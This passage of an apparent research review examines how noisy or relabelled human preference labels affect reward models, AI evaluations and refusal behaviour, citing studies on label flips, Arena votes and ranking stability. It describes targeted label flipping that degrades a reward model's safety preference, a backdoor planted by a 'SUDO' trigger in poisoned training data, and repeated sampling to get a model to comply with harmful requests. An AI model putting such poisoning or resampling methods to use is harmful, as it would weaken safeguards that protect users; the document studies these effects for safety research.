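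But when half the labels were random, only about 21% pointed the wrong way, and the other experiments also found moderate losses at that noise level. The reasoning scores show that these results vary for reasons other than label noise. Reasoning accuracy rose by more than ten points when the share of random labels went from 50% to 75%, and a model trained only on random labels still scored 66.8%. A change of one or two points in safety accuracy therefore means little. Average accuracy over mostly clear safety cases also doesn't measure accuracy on close ones, such as the sedative request.

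The same study moved labels up or down by one level at random. Average accuracy was 84.3% without noise and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% with it, even when every label moved. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so the model could lose much of the information about how strong each preference was and still learn which response was better.

*PaTaRM* (2025) found that a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance on RewardBench when half of its training labels were flipped. The paper's own model, which judges responses against written criteria, kept some of its ability to rank them. That ability must have come from earlier training, because labels flipped at that rate carry no information about which response is better. The model's peak performance was higher with 10–20% of labels flipped than with none, which the paper attributes to noise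 disrupting superficial shortcuts.

### Where human annotators fall on these curves

Placing human retests on these curves requires converting their flip rates into noise rates. The earlier conversion gives a minimum noise rate because it assumes all items are equally difficult.

| Retest | Flip rate | Noise rate if items are equally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, after two weeks | 25.6% | 15% |
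| AI responses, after three days | 32.0% | 20% |
| AI responses first called "much better" | 26.1% | 15% |
| AI responses first called "slightly better" | 41.4% | 29% |

The last three rows come from the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If many of their apparent flips were switches to "about the same", the overall flip rate could be as low as about 14%, which implies about 8% noise.

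DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, but Wu flipped HH-RLHF's original labels, which already contained human noise. The 16.3% is therefore not directly comparable to a noise rate of 15%. Wu estimates the existing noise at 10–15%, based on researchers and annotators agreeing on about 63% of comparisons. If both groups were equally noisy, that agreement rate implies about 25% noise. With 10–25% noise already in the labels, the total noise at which the margin halves is 23–33% for DeBERTa and 36–41% for Gemma. Most of the retest estimates are below both ranges, but the estimate for slight preferences is not.

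Wang and colleagues' win rates need the same adjustment, since they note that their 0% condition also contains noise. Ordinary human inconsistency already affects the win rate in that condition, so the fall from 85.4% to 80.4% shows only the effect of adding 20% random flips to human labels and excludes any loss from using human labels in the first place.

Unlike random flipping, reannotation leaves the noise rate unchanged if the annotators' odds stay fixed, but the errors in the April labels fall on different pairs from those in the March labels. Two models trained on the two sets should have similar accuracy and average margins. They could still disagree about particular requests, as Wu's models did on 11% of test pairs after 10% of the labels changed. That figure is only a rough guide, because Wu compared the original labels with a noisier version of them, not two equally noisy rounds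 of human judgement.

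## Reward models after a chosen subset is relabelled

Random flips do limited damage because most labels on any topic still favour the better response. This protection can fail if the flips all affect one kind of request. A dataset can then be more than 99% correct overall while most of its labels about dangerous medication are wrong.

### How 0.8% of the labels can reverse a preference

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 1,000 are about dangerous medication. In March, all 1,000 medication labels favour the safer response. In April, 800 of them favour the other response. These new errors make up only 0.8% of all labels in the dataset, but 80% of the medication labels.

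When a label has a 20% chance of favouring the safer response, the ideal reward margin is log(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39. A reward model that learned the April labels well would therefore score the less safe response higher. If the same 800 flips had been spread at random across all 100,000 pairs, a margin of 2.0 would have shrunk only to 1.94, and no preference would have reversed.

The usual summary figures would hardly change. If April's labels are independent draws, agreement on the medication pairs falls from 100% to 68%, but agreement across the whole dataset falls by 0.32 percentage points. That is less than the standard error in the earlier 10,000-pair example. Accuracy on a test set with the same mix of topics would fall by at most one percentage point, even if the model got every medication pair wrong.

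The other 99,000 pairs may do little to correct the error. To see why, suppose a reward model scores each response as

r = q + w × f

where q is the response's general quality, f is 1 if the response gives a dosing schedule for a dangerous drug and 0 if it does not, and w is the reward or penalty for giving one. In a pair about holiday plans, f is 0 for both responses, so w cancels out of the margin. Only pairs in which one response gives a schedule and the other does not provide evidence about w. If there are 1,000 such pairs, w depends on those 1,000 labels, however large the rest of the dataset is.

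In a real reward model, the same parameters affect many topics, so labels that reward caution elsewhere could limit the damage. The model can learn a general rule from the 800 flips only if the affected pairs have something in common that it can detect. If the pairs were unrelated, the flips would act much like random noise.

### A thousand relabelled votes about refusals

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on real preference votes from LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and choose the better one.

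The researchers wanted to find out which preferences a dataset contains without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of responses, they represented each response's meaning as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features, typically about four, from a fixed set of 32. GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

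Refusing had the largest effect on Arena votes, lowering a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points.

In the Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one model had typically refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that did not refuse. In an earlier version of the paper, Movva and colleagues printed four of these pairs, all requests for sexual or grotesque fiction. Some readers might find a refusal overcautious in one or two of them, so the votes are not all clear mistakes.

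The researchers then used the Arena votes to train a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. It was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer the wrong responses.

Next, they flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose as they flipped more labels, reaching 46.2% at 1,000. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. The flips removed a harmful preference, but the corrected model was still unreliable, getting more than half of the safety questions wrong.

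Those confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a gain of 37 points that grew with the number of flipped labels, but it could hide small losses elsewhere. The model might also have learned to favour refusals too broadly. Maths tests would not detect this, because a refusal is rarely a plausible answer to a maths problem.

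Arena votes may be unusually easy to shift in this way. The 32 features alone predicted the votes almost as well as a full reward model, scoring 0.700 against 0.716 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A few broad traits therefore accounted for most of what a reward model could learn from these votes, and refusing was one of the strongest. On HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so relabelling one trait might have less effect there.

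### What share of the votes changed

Movva and colleagues combined two public releases of Arena data. LMArena's *Arena Explorer* analyses the smaller one, which has about 100,000 conversations. LMArena (2025) published the larger one, which has about 140,000, with one vote per row. Together they hold about 240,000 votes, so flipping 1,000 votes changes about 0.4% of the data.

The relabelled votes were a larger share of the training data than of all the votes, because the researchers filtered the votes first. They removed conversations in languages other than English, which make up almost half of LMArena's recent data, and questions with objectively correct answers, such as coding problems. They also excluded ties when modelling preferences. The relabelled share of the training data was therefore at least 0.4% and may have been a few times that. If a quarter of the votes remained, for example,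 1,000 flips would be 1.7%.

### The same flips on a leaderboard

LMArena also uses the votes to rank AI models by Elo score, where a 50-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 57%. Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores after flipping the same 1,000 labels, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer, higher-ranked models tended to lose more points, which the researchers take as a sign that those models refuse less often.

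This calculation involves no reward model, so the ranking changed only because the votes did. But the shifts are surprisingly large. Each vote involves two models, so 1,000 flips change 2,000 results, or about 67 per model if they are spread evenly over 30 models. Changing 67 results would move a mid-ranked model by 50 points only if it had fewer than about 930 votes. Either the recalculation used far fewer than 240,000 votes, or a few comparisons carried unusual weight, for example by linking older models to newer ones. The change was therefore probably more concentrated than the 0.4% figure implies.

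### SAFER as a test of sensitivity

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change. They trained reward models with one billion and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, then flipped a small, deliberately chosen set of labels to see how far safety accuracy would fall. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random. The table gives accuracy on the safety part of the original RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%.

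| Labels flipped | 1B model, random flips | 1B model, chosen flips | 3B model, random flips | 3B model, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 93.9% | 82.2% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 93.9% | 75.1% |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels changes about 510 pairs. When the researchers chose which pairs to flip, the smaller model's error rate on safety rose from 7.7% to 16.9%. Flipping ten times as many pairs at random left its safety accuracy slightly above the starting figure. The larger model was more accurate throughout, but the chosen flips reduced its accuracy by almost as much.

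A developer who checked only general conversation would have missed the damage. With 0.5% chosen flips, chat accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.1% in the smaller model and from 89.1% to 90.8% in the larger one. Random flips at 5% lowered chat accuracy to 84.1% in the smaller model and 84.6% in the larger one, but barely changed safety accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing which 5% of labels to flip for the smaller model. One lowered safety accuracy to 77.7% and chat accuracy to 57.5%, not far above guessing. The other left safety at 91.9% and lowered chat to 76.8%. Including the random flips, the four sets of about 5,100 flips each had quite different effects.

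The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Shi and colleagues give one score for each setting, without error bars. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs and 358 chat pairs, so sampling error alone is about 1 point for safety and 1.6 for chat. The fall to 83.1% is also the largest they found when flipping a chosen 0.5% of labels. Across twelve variants of their method at that rate, the smaller model's safety accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 91.1% and averaged about 87%. A typical loss was about 5 points rather than 9, still much more than random flips caused.

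Flipping the chosen labels also did not reverse the models' preferences overall. With 5% of the labels flipped, the smaller model was still right on 72% of safety pairs. Nearly all the training data concerned safety, so about 97,000 unflipped pairs still supported the original preference, whereas in the medication example most of the relevant labels were wrong.

Removing labels had a smaller effect than reversing them. Shi and colleagues used their method to discard the 4% of pairs that seemed least helpful for safety, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. Reversing a label removes a correct example and adds a contrary one, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers discarded different pairs from the ones they had reversed, so the comparison is rough.

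### Would ordinary reannotation do the same?

One objection is that both teams chose which labels to flip. Movva and colleagues wanted to correct a dataset, and Shi and colleagues wanted to degrade one. Both teams reversed every label in their chosen set without having annotators judge the pairs again. A team that relabels its data in April has neither aim, and many of its flips will cancel out.

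The objection is right that a high flip rate alone would not produce these effects. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 medication labels favour the safer response in March, and 300 flip in April, a flip rate of 30%. If 150 flip each way, 700 labels still favour the safer response, and the ideal margin stays at log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. If all 300 flip away from the safer response, only 400 labels favour it, and the margin becomes −0.41.

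Natural flips would therefore act like the chosen ones only if they were concentrated in one kind of content that the reward model can recognise and most of them went in the same direction. They would reverse a preference only if there were also enough of them to overturn the existing majority in that content; fewer would only narrow the margin.

In a large subset, chance alone rarely makes most labels flip in the same direction. If annotators remain as likely as before to choose the safer response in each pair, the number of labels favouring that response typically changes between rounds by about the square root of the number of flips. With 300 flips among 1,000 pairs, this is about 17 labels, or 1.7% of the subset. With 12 flips among 40 pairs, it is about 3.5 labels, or 9%, so a small subset can shift noticeably even when annotators' standards haven't changed.

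Moving a large subset of labels requires a shared cause, and the Arena study provides partial evidence that such causes exist. The reward model that scored 8.9% on safety learned from votes exactly as visitors cast them. Nobody had selected those votes to do harm, yet they were concentrated on refusals and went mostly one way, and they gave the model a harmful preference. Movva and colleagues also cite Ivison and colleagues, who had found that training language models on Arena votes made them less safe.

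However, the same evidence suggests that asking the same kind of voters again would change little. If 95% of voters prefer the response that does not refuse, two rounds of votes on 1,000 such pairs would differ on about 95 pairs, but the total for each side would typically change by only about 10. The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs, and a change that large would not occur naturally without different people or different standards.

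A team could switch many labels on harmful prompts from favouring refusals to favouring compliance just by replacing annotators like those in HH-RLHF, who preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, with people like the Arena voters. This comparison is indirect because the two groups judged different prompts and responses.

Movva and colleagues found smaller differences within one dataset, Community Alignment, in which people from several countries compared responses to the same kinds of prompt. Preferences for traditional, cautious and authority-respecting choices varied by country. Recruiting more annotators from one country could therefore change the labels on advice about such choices while leaving most other labels unchanged.

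Replacing an AI labeller can have a similar effect. LMArena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, and the share tagged "instruction following" dropped after the company switched from a Llama model to a DeepSeek one. LMArena attributes most of the drop to the new model applying the tag more strictly. The labels are topic tags rather than preferences, but the change meets both conditions because it was concentrated in one category and went mainly in one direction.

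A few prolific people could also supply most of the labels on a rare topic. Arena visitors can vote repeatedly in one continuous conversation, and about 30% of votes come after the first in a session. The longest session in LMArena's data had 118 votes. If one person supplied most of the labels on a rare topic, replacing that person could change many labels at once.

These examples suggest that one-directional shifts could plausibly occur naturally, but they do not show how often reannotation causes them. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained reward models on two rounds of human judgements of the same pairs. A direct test would train several models on each round's labels and compare them on each kind of request. If the March models differed from the April models on medication requests more than models trained on the same labels differed from each other, the new labels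 would probably be the cause.

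## Which model behaviours and evaluation results inherit the instability

Whether a flipped label affects users depends on how developers use the reward model's scores. Developers average scores over thousands of items, which reduces the effect of most flips. They also turn some scores into yes-or-no decisions, which can magnify the effect. When they train a policy to produce high-scoring responses, training can favour those whose scores depend on the fewest labels.

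### Averages over many items

Suppose two AI systems answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team scores them against labels with 15% noise. About a quarter of those labels would flip in a second round of labelling. The systems give different answers to 200 questions, and the better system is right on 150 of them, so its true lead is 10 percentage points. Noise shrinks the measured lead to about 7 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across rounds. The better system would therefore score higher in practically every round.

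If the better system were right on only 105 of the 200 questions, its true lead would be 1 point. The measured lead would average 0.7 points, again with a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the weaker system would come first in roughly one round in four. Averaging therefore makes comparisons reliable when the systems clearly differ, but not when they are close.

Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem decades ago. They score each engine on a fixed set of documents and search topics, using assessors' judgements of which documents are relevant. Assessors often disagree, so Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether changing the assessor would change the ranking of the engines. Voorhees used test collections from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US standards institute NIST. In one experiment,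 Voorhees ranked the engines with different combinations of three independent sets of judgements on the same 48 topics, then compared the rankings.

The rankings were very similar. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of similarity between rankings, is 1 when two rankings have the same order and falls as more pairs of systems swap places. A tau of t means that (1 − t)/2 of the pairs are in opposite orders. NIST's slide *Consistency* gives a mean tau of 0.938, which means about 3% of pairs were swapped. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists a lower figure of 0.890 for Voorhees's study, or between 5% and 6% of pairs. The rankings were this similar even though, according to the same paper, the overlap between the assessors' judgements was only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

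Systems that answer questions instead of listing documents gave a similar result. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings based on different single judges, so on average fewer than 2% of pairs of systems changed order.

These findings apply to comparisons between systems, not to the scores themselves. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, which leaves their order much the same. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that absolute scores change with the assessor and mean little by themselves. If a developer reports that a model answered 91% of requests acceptably in March and 88% in April, a change of annotators could account for the whole difference.

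### When rankings become unstable

Parry and colleagues repeated the search experiment on a newer collection, the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track. It has 43 short queries with no explanation of what the user wants, and assessors grade each passage on a four-level scale. For each query, two new annotators from a group of eight researchers judged passages. One query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could refer to a phrase or to a film. The new judgements agreed poorly with the original ones, with an overlap of 0.15.

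The overall ranking still held. Tau was 0.879 with only the new judgements and 0.897 with a mix of new and original ones. But search systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than the rest, and several lost places under the new judgements.

Parry and colleagues had suspected that years of development on one collection might have fitted systems to the original assessors' opinions. Some of the drops in rank are consistent with that suspicion, but there are other explanations. For systems that use GPT-4o, the researchers point to the model's tendency to favour passages early in its input list.

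They also ranked passages by the new annotators' judgements, as if the annotators were search engines, and scored the rankings against the original labels. The ranking based on the annotators' average judgements scored about 0.81 out of 1 on the standard measure for the top ten results. The best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might be better at predicting one group of assessors' judgements than at finding what users want.

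*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of AI model rankings by repeatedly removing some annotators, recalculating the ranking and measuring how far each model moved. Its main dataset came from MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had compared answers from six language models. Annotators agreed on only 53% of paired judgements and were unanimous on 16.6% of the responses.

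Under majority voting, a model's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.26 places. The paper's own method reduced this to 0.20. It estimates each annotator's habits, such as strictness, and gives a response partial credit when its quality is uncertain. Removing one annotator can turn a two-to-one vote into a tie, but usually changes partial credit only slightly.

With all the annotators included, both methods ranked the six models in the same order. Under majority voting, the top three scored 0.79, 0.78 and 0.74, while the fourth scored 0.48. The third and fourth models are therefore much less likely to swap places than models within the top three. The top two did swap when ties were counted as wins.

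The method helps less when annotators mostly agree or when data are scarce. On two other datasets, rankings were perfectly stable under every method, but each dataset had only two systems with a wide gap between them. On 39 medical summaries with two annotators, partial credit gave less stable rankings than majority voting, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.50 places. Five of the six systems changed rank when the researchers switched methods. No system had more than eight summaries, so a single changed label could move its score considerably.

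A few unusual comparisons can also move a leaderboard that rests on many votes, as the shifts in Arena's Elo scores showed.

Noisy labels also make it harder to compare judges on a small test. Suppose experts label 100 pairs of responses, and 20% of the labels differ from the choice most experts would make. A judge that always made the majority choice would score about 80%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. Judges that made the majority choice 70% and 60% of the time would average 62% and 56%. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish those two judges. A score of 45% would not show that a judge was worse than chance, because guessing could also produce it.

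### Decisions near a threshold

A model asked for the sedative schedule must either give it or refuse. A small change in reward can reverse this decision, even if the average reward over all requests hardly changes.

Suppose 40 preference pairs each compare a refusal with a compliant response to the same kind of borderline request. In March, 21 labels favour refusing, and in April, 18 do. The previous section showed that chance alone can produce a change of this size when 12 of 40 labels flip. If nothing else in the dataset affects these requests, the ideal reward margin for refusing falls from log(21/19), or 0.10, to log(18/22), or −0.20.

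Policy training magnifies the difference. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and the penalty for moving away from it has strength β = 0.1. The optimal policy then refuses with probability sigmoid(margin/β).

| Labels favouring refusal | Reward margin | Chance that the ideal policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 40 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 18 of 40 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 38 of 40 | 2.94 | over 99.9% |
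| 35 of 40 | 1.95 | over 99.9% |

The last two rows also differ by three labels, but the policy behaves almost the same in both because both margins are far from zero. Real training would usually produce a smaller change than the one between the first two rows, because labels on other requests also influence the reward model and developers usually stop training before the policy reaches its ideal form.

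A reward model's choice between two responses also has a threshold, since the choice reverses when the margin between their scores crosses zero. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied how such choices changed when a public reward model was trained on HH-RLHF. It compared the model with an earlier version trained only on other datasets, and checked both against the 160,800 human labels in HH-RLHF.

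| Before training on HH-RLHF | After training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | Matched the label | 48% |
| Contradicted the label | Matched the label | 26% |
| Contradicted the label | Contradicted the label | 18% |
| Matched the label | Contradicted the label | 8% |

After training, the model still contradicted 26% of the labels it had learned from. This is not necessarily a failure, because earlier estimates put the noise in HH-RLHF at between 10% and 25%, and a model that always chose the response most people prefer would contradict that share of the labels.

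Revel and colleagues found other signs that noisy labels are part of the cause. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of each response. It favoured neither response in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both times, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. The lower agreement could mean that some human labels were wrong, or that the two models share a bias.

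The earlier version matched only 57% of the labels, not far above guessing, so many of its matches were probably luck. The 8% of pairs in the last row therefore may not reflect damage from training. If the two versions' choices had been unrelated, about 15% of pairs would have fallen into that row.

The study shows that individual disagreements remain even though the average is reasonably good. It does not show which of these disagreements would change with new labels, because nobody relabelled the pairs.

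### Refusals that change between runs

Some refusals change even when the model stays the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called a seed determines the particular random choices. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classed each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

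Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one kind of response across 20 responses. A single differing response was enough to count, so these figures are not the rate at which two runs would disagree. When a different judge classified the responses of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common of the 20 decisions 92.5% of the time.

The share of requests with mixed decisions also depends on how responses are classified. Across the four models, the average was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal.

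Mixed decisions were most common where the boundary of harm was unclear. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same class, which put those requests below Larsen's stability threshold. None of the 15 self-harm requests fell below it. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and 15 is a small sample, but the pattern fits the threshold explanation.

A user can exploit a borderline decision by asking again. Larsen found that in half of the cases where a model had complied with a request at least once, a user would need no more than about two attempts, on average, to get it to comply.

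Some of this variation had causes other than the random choice of words. Sampling is off at temperature 0, so the seed should make no difference, yet between 5% and 12% of requests still had mixed decisions. Larsen attributes part of this to small numerical differences in the computer's calculations. The judge was also inconsistent when Qwen 2.5, one of the four models, gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests. For nine of those requests, the judge gave the identical responses different labels.

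None of this measures label instability, because Larsen did not change any training labels or retrain any model. A model trained on perfectly consistent labels could still refuse a borderline request only 60% of the time. Two responses to that request would then lead to different decisions 48% of the time.

To find out whether new labels change how often a model refuses, researchers would need many responses from models trained on each round of labels. If two models each had a true refusal rate of 60%, their measured rates would typically differ by about 15 percentage points with 20 responses per model, and about 5 points with 200.

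### Reversals caused by rewording

A reward model can also reverse its preference when someone rewrites the responses without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested several ways to cause this. In one, GPT-4o repeatedly replaced the words that most affected the scores until the preference reversed. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one.

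These tests change the text but not the annotators' labels, so they do not measure label instability. The sensitivity could come from perfectly repeatable labels, for example if annotators consistently preferred responses with reassuring phrases.

The researchers trained a small correction to the reward model's scores, without collecting new labels or retraining the model. On harmlessness pairs, the correction restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of cases where added sentences had reversed it, depending on the model, but in only 21% to 65% of cases where rewriting had reversed it. Relabelling the same pairs would not necessarily fix either problem.

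The experiment cannot show how common such reversals are, because the main tests included only pairs whose preferences the researchers had already reversed. A rough indication comes from Revel and colleagues, who had a small language model rewrite a random 1% of HH-RLHF pairs. The share of human labels that the reward model matched fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in this figure, so more than 3% of the individual preferences may have changed.

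In one case, the training data does cause the instability. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a model whose preferences reverse when the word "SUDO" appears in a prompt, because 10% of its training examples were deliberately corrupted to have that effect. Planned errors that all push in the same direction can therefore create a hidden behaviour, but ordinary reannotation would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern.

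### Responses that training data seldom cover

Researchers normally measure a reward model's error on responses like those in its training data, but a policy may come to produce different ones. Training the policy makes high-scoring responses more common, including initially rare ones that the reward model scores too highly.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a low average error in the reward model does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than the best possible policy.

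| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual schedule | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Referral to a pharmacist | 49.5% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dangerously fast schedule | 1% | 0 | 1.0 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99% of the data and off by 1.0 on the rest, so its average error is only 0.01. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will always give the dangerously fast schedule. It earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 0.8, so its regret is 0.8.

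A low enough average error would prevent this failure in a given dataset. Here the error would have to be below 0.008 to guarantee that the dangerous response could not overtake the gradual schedule. If that response made up only 0.1% of the data, the limit would be 0.0008, so no single level of average error is safe for every dataset.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps, but may not be enough. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses as often as they appear in the data. The ideal policy then gives the dangerous schedule about 10% of the time when β is 0.1 and 49% when β is 0.05, up from 1% in the starting model. With the correct rewards, training would have almost eliminated that response.

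The theorem concerns reward errors in general, including those that involve no flipped labels. Label instability matters here because few labels determine the score of a rare response. In 1,000 pairs with the shares above, only about 20 would include the dangerous schedule. If 95% of annotators reject it, chance is very unlikely to reverse most of those labels. But one annotator with an unusual view could have supplied most of the labels, or the data might not include the schedule at all, leaving the reward model to extrapolate from other topics.

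Even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's likely responses similar rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with the variance of those rewards and proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

If label noise halved every reward margin, the variance would fall to a quarter, and this lower limit would rise by a factor of about 1.6 unless developers rescaled the rewards.

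*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tests the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating the scores of an existing reward model as the true rewards. Compressing those scores without changing their order produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones.

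After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because policies trained with less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. It also matters more in best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the N responses. In Wu's experiment, however, noisy labels reduced the gains.

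The paper did not use relabelled data, so it leaves open whether March and April reward models with equal accuracy would train different policies.

### Where the evidence is direct, indirect or absent

In the table below, direct evidence means that researchers changed the labels or annotators and measured the result named in the row. Indirect evidence supports the mechanism or comes from measuring a related kind of instability.

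| Behaviour or result | How it inherits label instability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of responses | Random flips mostly cancel, but a higher noise rate lowers quality | Direct for added random noise, from Wu and from Wang and colleagues |
| Ranking of clearly different systems | Very little, because a wide gap outweighs the noise | Direct for search engines, from Voorhees and Parry and colleagues; indirect for language models |
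| Ranking of close systems | A few labels or annotators can decide the order | Direct, from Bonagiri and colleagues and from Arena votes that Movva and colleagues flipped |
| Absolute evaluation scores | Stricter or more lenient annotators move every score | Direct for search engines, from Voorhees |
| Reward model's choice between similar responses | A small change in margin reverses the choice | Direct for added random noise, from Wu; indirect from Revel and colleagues |
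| Reward model's preference for safe responses | Flips in one direction change a general preference | Direct for deliberately chosen flips, from Movva and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues |
| Trained model's refusal of borderline requests | Policy training magnifies a small change near the threshold | Indirect; Larsen measured variation between runs of unchanged models |
| Responses that are rare in the training data | Few labels set their scores, and training can make them common | Indirect, from the theorem of Fluri and colleagues |
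| Speed of policy training | Labels change how far apart the rewards are | Indirect, from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* |
| Reversals after harmless rewording | Unstable labels might teach a model to rely on superficial wording | Absent for ordinary reannotation; *Preference Instability in Reward Models* changed the text instead |

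## Rare cases with high stakes

The fifth premise is that the flips a model learns from include some on rare, high-stakes cases. The sedative request is rare because few pairs in the dataset resemble it, severe because a bad answer could lead to a seizure, and ambiguous because annotators are divided over it. Ambiguity makes the label likely to flip, rarity keeps the flip from showing up in dataset-wide statistics, and severity determines how much harm a wrong answer can do. A case can have any one of these properties without the others, so evidence that severe or rare cases exist does not show that their labels are unstable.

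### How a change in one topic escapes notice

Suppose 100 of 10,000 preference pairs concern dangerous medication, and every pair receives two labels each month. In March, the annotators agree on 90 of the medication pairs. In April, they agree on only 50, as they would by tossing coins. Agreement across the dataset falls by 40 matches, or 0.4 percentage points, which is about one standard error for a dataset of this size. If the team collects second labels for only 500 randomly chosen pairs, about five of them will concern medication, and the same drop will reduce the number of matches by about two.

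A team that measured the medication pairs separately would almost certainly notice the change, since a fall from 90% to 50% on 100 pairs is nearly seven standard errors. But this measurement would not detect a reversal shared by all the annotators.

Some subjects appear in far fewer than 1% of messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of the first kind and one of the second. For this reason, OpenAI also tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations.

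OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Suppose a detector scans a million messages, 500 of which concern suicide. It catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags about 10,400 messages, only 450 of them correctly. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.9% would remove about 1,000 flags, twice the number of real cases.

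### Agreement on a rare label

Sometimes the label itself is rare, as when annotators mark a few responses in a large dataset as harmful. Suppose two annotators each flag 100 of 10,000 responses, and 50 of their flags coincide:

| | Second annotator: flagged | Second annotator: not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: flagged | 50 | 50 |
| First annotator: not flagged | 50 | 9,850 |

Suppose two annotators each flag 100 of the same 10,000 responses, with only 50 flagged responses in common. They agree on 9,900 responses, or 99%, but someone who flagged nothing would also agree with the first annotator 99% of the time. Comparing the total number of flags would not reveal the disagreement either, because both totals are 100. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a similar pattern in 400 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which annotators labelled twice. They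 marked 162 items harmful in one set of labels and 170 in the other, but kappa was only 0.50.

In the 10,000-response example, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02%. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. A simpler measure ignores the responses that neither annotator flagged:

positive agreement = 2 × number flagged by both / (first annotator's flags + second annotator's flags)

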